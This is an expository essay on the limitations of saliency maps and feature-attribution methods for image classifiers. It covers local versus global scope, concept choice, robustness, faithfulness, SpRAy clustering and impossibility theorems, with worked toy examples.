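# Limitations of saliency maps: one input at a time, no choice of concept, and vulnerability to adversarial perturbation

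## What a saliency map is and what is said against it

A saliency map is an array of scores showing how much each pixel or region of an image mattered to a neural network's output. It is usually shown as a heatmap laid over the image. For example, when a network labels a photograph "cat", the map may be brightest over the cat's head. Any procedure that produces such scores is called an attribution method, and dozens exist. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count attribution among the dominant ways people inspect complex models.

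Some of this popularity is deserved. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Their saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the search results turned out to be skewed by gender, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90%.

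In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) objected that a saliency map explains only one picture, that its user cannot choose the concepts it picks up, and that it may be vulnerable to adversarial attack. How far these objections apply depends on what the methods compute, so the arithmetic comes first.

### From pixels to a map

An image classifier is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A colour photograph goes in as a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Out comes one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

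$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Saliency methods usually start from the logit, a class's raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses this score instead of the probability to generate images that represent a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall.

Changing one pixel slightly can change the network's score. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), the smallest change that an eight-bit image allows lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the pixel approximates the partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels. Estimating it by changing one pixel at a time would take one run of the network per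 pixel, plus one for the original image. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is the size of each derivative:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image they took the largest of a pixel's three values. Their justification started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any one image it is almost linear, and the gradient gives the weights of that local approximation.

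A second map, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by a pixel's value makes sense as a measure of the pixel's contribution. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that in a linear system, weight times value is exactly what a pixel adds to the total. They also point out that a pixel with value zero never appears on the map. If black is zero, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will not show the ball.

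Both maps share a further weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrated with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb is over by the time $x$ reaches 1. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, the gradient is zero, and both maps give no credit to the only variable there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (for images, usually a black picture), walks in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

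$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so multiplying them gives the variable a score of 1, the full rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that their method is the only one that satisfies certain axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four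 new sets of axioms that single out the method within a stated class of methods.

A toy model with two pixels shows how the maps differ. Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the logit be $S = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 1$. An image with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$ has a logit of $0.8 + 1.8 + 1 = 3.6$. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the integral for each pixel equals its weight, and integrated gradients multiplies that weight by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

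| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | no particular meaning |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline (0, 0) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6, which is 3.6 − 1 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline (1, 1) | −3.2 | −0.2 | −3.4, which is 3.6 − 7 |

The plain gradient ranks pixel 1 first, while gradient times input ranks pixel 2 first. Using a white baseline puts pixel 1 first again by a wide margin, but with a negative score, because the pixel's darkness lowers the logit. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient is the rate at which the logit would change, gradient times input is the amount a pixel contributes compared with black, and the white baseline changes that comparison to white. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on such assumptions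 and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state them.

The first row of the table would be 4 and 2 for every image, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. A single gradient map therefore covers all inputs, and no change to the input can alter it. Both advantages disappear in a deep network, where the gradient depends on the image.

### Other ways to make a map

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the speckle in plain gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to copies of the image, computed a gradient map for each copy and averaged the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well on their examples, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement.

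Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network's activations form a stack of small grids that still follow the layout of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues weighted each grid by the gradient of the logit, averaged over that grid, then added the grids up and set negative values to zero. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the VGG-16 network), but it separates the classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers only the cat.

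Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. A conservation rule keeps the total the same at every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs on every input can still receive different LRP maps, because the maps depend on each network's internal structure.

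Masking methods need no gradients. They hide parts of the image and record the resulting score, an idea that goes back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dimmed random combinations of regions and gave each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible. LIME, an older method, draws random samples around the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. It uses superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels, which Petsiuk and colleagues argue may not capture the right regions.

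### The objections, and the three properties behind them

Kim and Martin Wattenberg had both worked on SmoothGrad, a saliency method, before they and their colleagues proposed TCAV, which tests a whole class for a concept the user picks. In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues grant that a saliency map often finds relevant regions and puts a number on each pixel, but they raise two objections in a short passage on earlier methods. Since a map depends on one picture, people "have to manually assess each picture in order to draw a class-wide conclusion". Users also can't control which concepts the map picks up. To illustrate both points, they ask how important the ears were to the prediction "cat" if the saliency maps of two different cat pictures show brighter ears in one than in the other.

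Saliency maps for different inputs are hard to compare, partly because software usually rescales each map separately before displaying it. In the recipe that Mucsányi and colleagues take from SmoothGrad, the map's lowest score becomes 0, its 99th percentile becomes 1, and higher scores are clipped to 1. Suppose the ears have a raw score of 2 in two cat pictures and the lowest score is 0 in both, but the 99th percentile is 4 in one and 10 in the other. The ears then appear at brightness 0.5 in the first map and 0.2 in the second, though the network was equally sensitive to them in both.

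Even on the same scale, the two maps cover only two images. Someone could outline the ears in a thousand cat photographs and average the scores inside the outlines. This would show how sensitive the network tends to be to pixels in that part of a cat, but not whether the ears' shape, their fur, or their edge against the background mattered, because a saliency map scores locations, not shapes or textures.

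So the ears question contains two separate complaints, and the remark about attacks adds another. It helps to keep three properties apart.

Scope is how many inputs an explanation covers. Kim and colleagues call an explanation local if it holds for one data point and its neighbours, and global if it holds for most of a class. All the saliency maps described above are local when the network is deep. This includes integrated gradients, because its path from a black picture, though long, ends at one particular image. Vocabulary is the set of terms an explanation uses, such as pixels, patches, or concepts that people can name. Robustness is whether the explanation survives small changes to the input.

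An explanation can avoid one of these limitations and still have another. In the same paper as their saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues described a way to generate an image that represents a class. The method starts from a blank image and adjusts it to maximize $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where the second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. The resulting image represents the class as a whole, so the explanation isn't limited to one input. But it is still an array of pixels, and a person has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether the swirls in it are ears.

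Kim and colleagues themselves provide the reverse case, an explanation that uses a concept the user chose but covers only one input. They represent a concept such as "striped" by a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of the concept from other inputs. For a single picture, they then compute how fast the logit rises as the activations move along that direction. The result is one number about stripes, and it is as local as any heatmap.

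The toy model with two pixels is a third combination. Its plain gradient is perfectly global and perfectly robust, but it can explain the model only in terms of those two pixels. Fixing one limitation therefore need not fix the others. For example, SmoothGrad may make a map steadier, but the map still explains only one picture, and only in terms of pixels.

### Adversarial perturbation and faithfulness

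Kim and colleagues were most cautious in their criticism of saliency maps' robustness. They cited findings that maps of randomised networks resemble those of trained ones, and that shifting the input by a constant can change a map considerably. They then wrote that maps "may also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks", but cited only one paper for this and reported no experiment of their own.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that, unlike noise, is deliberately chosen to make a model's result go wrong. In the original form of the attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit, that makes the network assign $x + \delta$ to a different class from $x$. In an attack on a saliency map, or attribution attack, the attacker looks for a change that alters the map but leaves the prediction the same.

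Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, but they tested only noise designed to change the model's prediction. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned more than 0.9999 probability to "airliner", while the probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located the animals. The experiment doesn't show whether they would do so if the noise were designed to change the maps.

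Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from an image to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. The noise was not an attack, but the result suggests that an attacker could exploit this sensitivity.

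Whether such a swing counts against the map depends on a separate standard called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network actually uses. Robustness doesn't measure this. No perturbation could change a map that gave every pixel of every image the same score, but that map would explain nothing. Whether a map looks sensible to a person doesn't measure faithfulness either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A faithful map should highlight the road, but it would then score lower on a test that compares maps with hand-drawn boxes around cars.

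Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that do not involve people. The deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and tracks the probability of the predicted class, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to an earlier test of this kind because a photograph with missing pixels is unlike the training data, so the probability may drop for that reason alone. Petsiuk and colleagues noted a related problem with inserting pixels, since the network may classify an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. They started the insertion test from a blurred image to reduce this effect.

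Selvaraju and colleagues instead compared Grad-CAM with maps made by covering patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an earlier gradient method. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, and the comparison does favour it, though 0.254 is a weak correlation.

Part of the problem is the idea of faithfulness itself. A plain gradient is faithful to the network in that it gives the exact rate at which the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel alone. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that anyone wants to know this, because people ask why the network called the picture a cat, not why it did so compared with an infinitesimally different picture. They also argue that no explanation much simpler than the network can include all the true causes of its output, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. Researchers have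 not agreed on how to measure that degree. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

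## Why a map of one input does not explain a class

A claim such as "the ears matter" can be local, about one photograph of a cat, or global, about how the network recognises cats in general. A saliency map directly supports only the local claim, because its scores depend on the network and one image.

A saliency method computes each map at one input, and the network may use its features differently at another. A claim about a whole class therefore needs many maps and a rule for combining them. Whether feature use varies between inputs depends on the network. A linear model applies the same weights at every input, so this argument does not apply to it.

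*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements of iris flowers to illustrate the difference between explaining one prediction and explaining a class. A linear classifier that separates one species from two others relies on sepal width for every flower, while a non-linear one relies on different combinations of width and length for different flowers. Similarly, for the paper's deep network, the wheelhouse is the best indicator of a ship in some photographs, and the sails or the bow in others. Someone who had seen only the map with the sails would understand that prediction but have the wrong idea of how the network recognizes ships in general.

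### Two features multiplied

Collecting more maps isn't enough to explain a class, because the rule for combining them can destroy the information they hold. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and consider only the four inputs where each feature is 1 or −1. The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1)$. The table compares it with the gradient of the sum $x_1 + x_2$.

| Input | Product | Gradient of the product | Sum | Gradient of the sum |
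|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

The two inputs where the product is 1, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), form a class. Both features decide the output, because flipping the sign of either one turns 1 into −1. Raising either feature raises the output at (1, 1) but lowers it at (−1, −1), so the two maps cancel when averaged. Each map is correct, but their average of (0, 0) suggests that neither feature matters.

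Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives (1, 1). The sum of the two features has the same average, even though its outputs for these two inputs are 2 and −2. So this average cannot distinguish a model that checks whether two features agree from a model that adds them.

Integrated gradients avoids this cancellation, but its scores don't show whether the features interact. With (0, 0) as the baseline, each feature of the product scores ½ at both inputs. The features of $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ get the same scores, even though they contribute separately and flipping the sign of either one doesn't change the output.

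A richer summary can keep some of what the averages lose. For each input, multiply every entry of the gradient by every other entry, arrange the products in a square matrix, and average the matrices over the data. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Over all four inputs, the product and the sum have these matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

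Both diagonals are (1, 1), as before. The other entries differ because the product's two derivatives have the same sign only half the time. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) builds a dataset-level diagnostic on this matrix and contrasts it with methods that produce a separate map for each input. It also describes a framework for tabular data that measures importance using only the diagonal, which would miss the difference in this example. Averaging over only the two inputs where the product is 1 would also miss it, because the two matrices are then identical. The full matrix is also very large for images. For greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels each, it would have about 2.5 billion entries.

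### Photographs do not line up

In the toy example, feature 1 means the same thing in every input, but a given pixel may belong to a cat's ear in one photograph and to the sofa in the next. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged their network's heatmaps for ships, the brightest region was the centre of the image. The wheelhouses, sails and bows were no longer visible, and the average showed little more than where photographers tend to put ships.

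Averaging does preserve features that appear in the same place across images. If every image of a class had the same logo in the same corner, an average map could expose a network that relied on it. Averaging also works better on aligned data such as MNIST, a collection of small, centred pictures of handwritten digits. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) uses MNIST to compare several ways of explaining a model trained on data that stays with separate clients. One method makes a template for each class. It divides each integrated-gradients map by the sum of its absolute scores, so that no single image dominates, and averages the results, first within each client and then on a central server. This corrects for differences in scale, but scores of opposite sign can still cancel, and photographs of cats would still not line up.

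Another approach is to average over parts of objects instead of pixel positions. Global Saliency, which Pfau and colleagues proposed in 2019, averages attributions over predefined segments, so that a part counts as the same part wherever it appears. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also aggregates maps over segments, but points out that a score of, say, 15 for a segment means little by itself. The segments also need names, which the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for cutting images into pieces, does not provide by default. Without names, software cannot tell which piece of one photograph corresponds to which piece of another. TCAV does not use positions and instead counts how often a chosen concept raises the logit across a class. Other methods search for recurring concepts automatically.

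### Showing a person a few well-chosen inputs

Perhaps a person, rather than a formula, should draw the conclusion by looking at several maps. This requires someone to choose the examples sensibly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took this approach when they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They assumed that a user has the patience to look at only $B$ explanations, and designed a procedure for choosing them.

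The procedure, submodular pick, starts by explaining every input in a collection. It puts the results in a table with one row per input and one column per feature, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. For text, the features are words. Each feature then receives an overall importance:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The goal is to choose $B$ rows that maximize the total importance of the features appearing in at least one of them. A second document that contributes the same words as the first adds nothing to this total. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm adds one row at a time, always choosing the row that increases the total most. This greedy method guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

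"Why Should I Trust You?" tests submodular pick, a method for choosing which inputs to explain, with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94.0% of the standard test data but only 57.3% of a fresh set of web pages, because it had learned from headers and authors' names. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone going by the standard test would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations of six documents usually picked the better one, and did so more often when the documents were chosen by submodular pick than when they were chosen at random. In a second task, workers deleted words they thought the classifier should ignore, averaging 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random documents. The resulting classifiers did better on the web pages.

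So selection helps, at least for text. But the table holds absolute weights, so the earlier problem with the product returns. If the local weights are the gradients, both inputs of the class have the row (1, 1). Once the algorithm has picked one, the other adds no coverage, even though its weights have the opposite signs.

*Why Should I Trust You?* leaves the image version of the procedure to future work. A word is the same feature in every document, but the patches that LIME uses have no counterpart from one image to the next. The importance score would need features that can be compared across images, such as colour histograms.

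Its well-known image experiment therefore used examples that the researchers selected themselves. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The ten included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and the classifier got both wrong. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

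This is decent evidence that people can draw a correct conclusion about a class from a handful of maps. But the task was easy because the classifier used the same strategy on every picture. If a network used a strategy on only one picture in five, a random sample of ten pictures would include no examples of it about 11% of the time. For a strategy used on one picture in fifty, that rises to about 82%.

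### Dataset-wide SHAP summaries

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, argue that local explanations can be combined into a global one if the analyst keeps all of them. Their method uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

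Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be 1 or −1, with all four inputs equally likely, and consider the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). Before either feature is known, the expected output is 0. It stays at 0 after we learn that $x_1$ is 1, because $x_2$ could still be 1 or −1, and rises to 1 after we learn $x_2$. In this order, $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the reverse order, $x_1$ gets it all, so averaging the two orders gives each feature ½. At (1, −1), the same calculation gives each feature −½.

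A common way to summarise a dataset is to average the absolute SHAP values of each feature. This gives ½ and ½ for both the product and the function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so the averages don't distinguish the two. Lundberg and colleagues also object that such single numbers mix up how large an effect is with how common it is. A feature that adds 10 to the score of one patient in a hundred, and nothing for the rest, has the same average as a feature that adds 0.1 for everybody, and a doctor would want to know which of these it is.

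Their summary plots instead draw a dot for every individual's SHAP value. In a model of mortality built on 14,407 people and 79 features, they used these plots to find rare risk factors with large effects. Plotting all the values also distinguishes the two toy functions. For the product, inputs with $x_1 = 1$ have SHAP values of ½ and −½ for that feature, and the spread shows that its effect depends on something else. For $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the value at $x_1 = 1$ is always ½. Lundberg and colleagues also compute interaction values, which split each explanation into effects of single features and effects of pairs. For the product at (1, 1), the single-feature effects are zero and the pair accounts for the whole output.

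This answers the objection about scope using only local explanations. It works because the data is a table, where the age column means age in every row, and because the models are decision trees, for which Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm. They estimated that general-purpose approximations would need almost two days of processor time for one of their smaller datasets, and over three years for the interaction values. Images have far more features, and the same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and a sofa in another, so a plot of its SHAP values across a thousand photographs would mix unrelated things.

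Analysts can also group the explanations before summarising them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) clustered 2,000 people in census data by their SHAP values and found subgroups whose incomes were predicted for similar reasons. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) averages the values within each cluster, and in a simulation it found four groups, a finer division than the target classes. The groups depend on the model as well as the data, and *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) examines how they change when a different model makes the predictions.

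Grouping the maps before averaging them would also have kept the gradients of the product from cancelling. The maps (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fall into separate clusters, and each cluster's average accurately describes its members.

### Spectral relevance analysis and the horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this idea to images. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in the image and separates the classes with a linear rule. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. On horses, the network had an average precision of 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45%, so the test scores gave little reason to prefer either.

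The two classifiers' heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), looked different. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small line of text saying where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

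The maps suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag from its picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag in. They call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's decision.

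Finding the tag this way required someone to look at the right maps. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, is their attempt to make the search systematic:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance within each cell. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.
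3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use spectral clustering to find groups in the resulting network of links.
4. Look for a sudden jump in the eigenvalues that the clustering produces, which indicates how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Optionally, draw all the maps as points on a plane, with similar ones close together, using a technique called t-SNE.

The mathematics is in steps 3 and 4. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Put these numbers in a matrix $W$, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with each map's number of links, and form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. With four maps linked in two separate pairs, for instance, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are seldom so cleanly separated. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins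 the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump still comes after the second, so the answer is still two groups. (The researchers used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps showed gaps after the third and fourth values. The maps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance fell on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other trappings of show jumping. In the other two, it fell on the source tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. The deep network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs. The four groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and sorting the photographs alone could not have revealed them.

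Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. The bottom left corner stood out because the tag sits in the same place across pictures, and this alone would have been a strong hint. Clustering also separated the tag from the hurdles and the horses, and showed which pictures belonged to each.

The class "aeroplane" is a better argument for SpRAy, because there it revealed something the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly smooth blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. SpRAy showed that the aeroplane heatmaps fell into distinct groups, and changing the style of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

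SpRAy sorts the maps into groups automatically, but people recognised one group as source tags and another as hurdles. The paper's description of the horse strategies as found "without any human interaction" is therefore true only of the sorting. People also have to decide whether a strategy is acceptable. Relying on a source tag is plainly a mistake. Relying on hurdles may be harmless in an archive of sports photographs and may fail on a farm, and the maps don't show which use matters.

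Choosing the number of groups also takes judgement. When groups overlap heavily, the jump in the eigenvalues disappears, as Lapuschkin and colleagues show with simulated data. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which scaled the method up, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. It plots the output of the spectral step instead of the raw maps, so that the visible groups match the computed ones more closely.

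SpRAy also inherits the maps' dependence on position. Two of the four horse groups were one strategy, relying on the tag, which SpRAy split because the tag lands in a different spot when upright and wide photographs are reduced to the same square. It seems more worrying that a misleading cue appearing in a different place in each photograph might never form a group. The absence of a suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on misleading cues.

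Researchers still use SpRAy. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to a classifier of brain scans, clustered both the scans and their heatmaps, and computed a mean heatmap for each group. This suits brain scans better than everyday photographs, because a brain fills roughly the same part of every scan. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. It argues that inspecting individual heatmaps cannot show that a model consistently avoids Clever Hans behaviour, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues had stressed how much time and labour this inspection takes. It also notes that they never explained why they preferred spectral clustering to other clustering methods.

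### When one input is what matters

A local explanation does have the right scope for someone concerned with a single decision, such as a patient or a loan applicant. The applicant wants to know why the bank's model rejected her, and a summary of how it treats applicants in general could even mislead her if her case is unusual. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise argue that a doctor needs to be able to verify a single decision, because one wrong decision can endanger a life.

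This reply is correct, so being local is a limitation only for someone with a question about the class, such as the bank's regulator, and not for the applicant. But it depends on the assumption that a local method explains the model's behaviour near the one input it covers, which is unsafe for some of the most popular methods.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied questions such as "would a higher credit score raise this applicant's chances?" and "does the watermark on this X-ray affect the predicted probability of disease?" Each question is about what the model would do if one feature of a given input changed by up to some amount $\delta$. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the summing rule described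 earlier for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may also be a set of inputs, in which case the comparison is with their average output. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorems assume that the feature can vary within a range around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, as a black picture usually does. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, unlike linear models.

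Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. The reason is easiest to see with one pixel of value 0.5 and a black baseline of 0. Completeness fixes the pixel's score at $f(0.5) - f(0)$. Now take three models:

- The first falls from 0 at the baseline to −0.1 at a pixel value of 0.4, then climbs steadily and crosses zero at 0.5.
- The second is its mirror image, climbing to 0.1 and then falling through zero at 0.5.
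- The third is zero everywhere.

The pixel's score is 0 in all three models. But near the pixel's actual value, brightening it raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's. The example extends to a full image by linearity, since a model that depends on only one pixel gives that pixel the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks at the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any test based on a complete and linear method,

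$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. A positive score does not mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output. They cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome measure.

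Using a smaller neighbourhood does not help, because the score still depends on the distant baseline. The plain gradient does better. In the example it is 1, −1 and 0 for the three models, which tells them apart, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes it can always distinguish a feature that matters from one that doesn't. It has no such guarantee for larger changes, such as an applicant raising her credit score by 100 points.

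The theorems concern what a user can infer from the scores of an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

It is less certain how much this matters in practice, since a guarantee has to hold for the worst possible model and the scores may be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. They show that for a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the actual slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they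 varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems. The experiment tested individual pixels, ten sampled per test, while almost everyone who uses a heatmap looks at regions. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so looking at regions gives no guarantee either.

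The theorems are about one input at a time, but they also matter for attempts to build a global explanation from local ones. A function of one pixel can cross zero at a thousand values as easily as at one. A watermark can therefore score zero in a thousand images even if the network responds to it in every one, and neither averaging nor clustering the scores could reveal this. The finding about the source tag was secure because Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag and saw the prediction change.

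Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what the question is, then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For models whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is impractical for checking every region of a photograph. The loan applicant's case takes little computation, because the bank can raise the credit score in her file, leave everything else as it is, and run the model again.

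## Why a map cannot answer questions about a chosen concept

A bank can test how a credit score affects a model's decision because the score is a field in the applicant's file. A photograph has only pixels and no field for "striped", and a saliency map does not let the user choose stripes as the concept to measure. The user therefore cannot use the map to test whether stripes led a network to label an animal "zebra".

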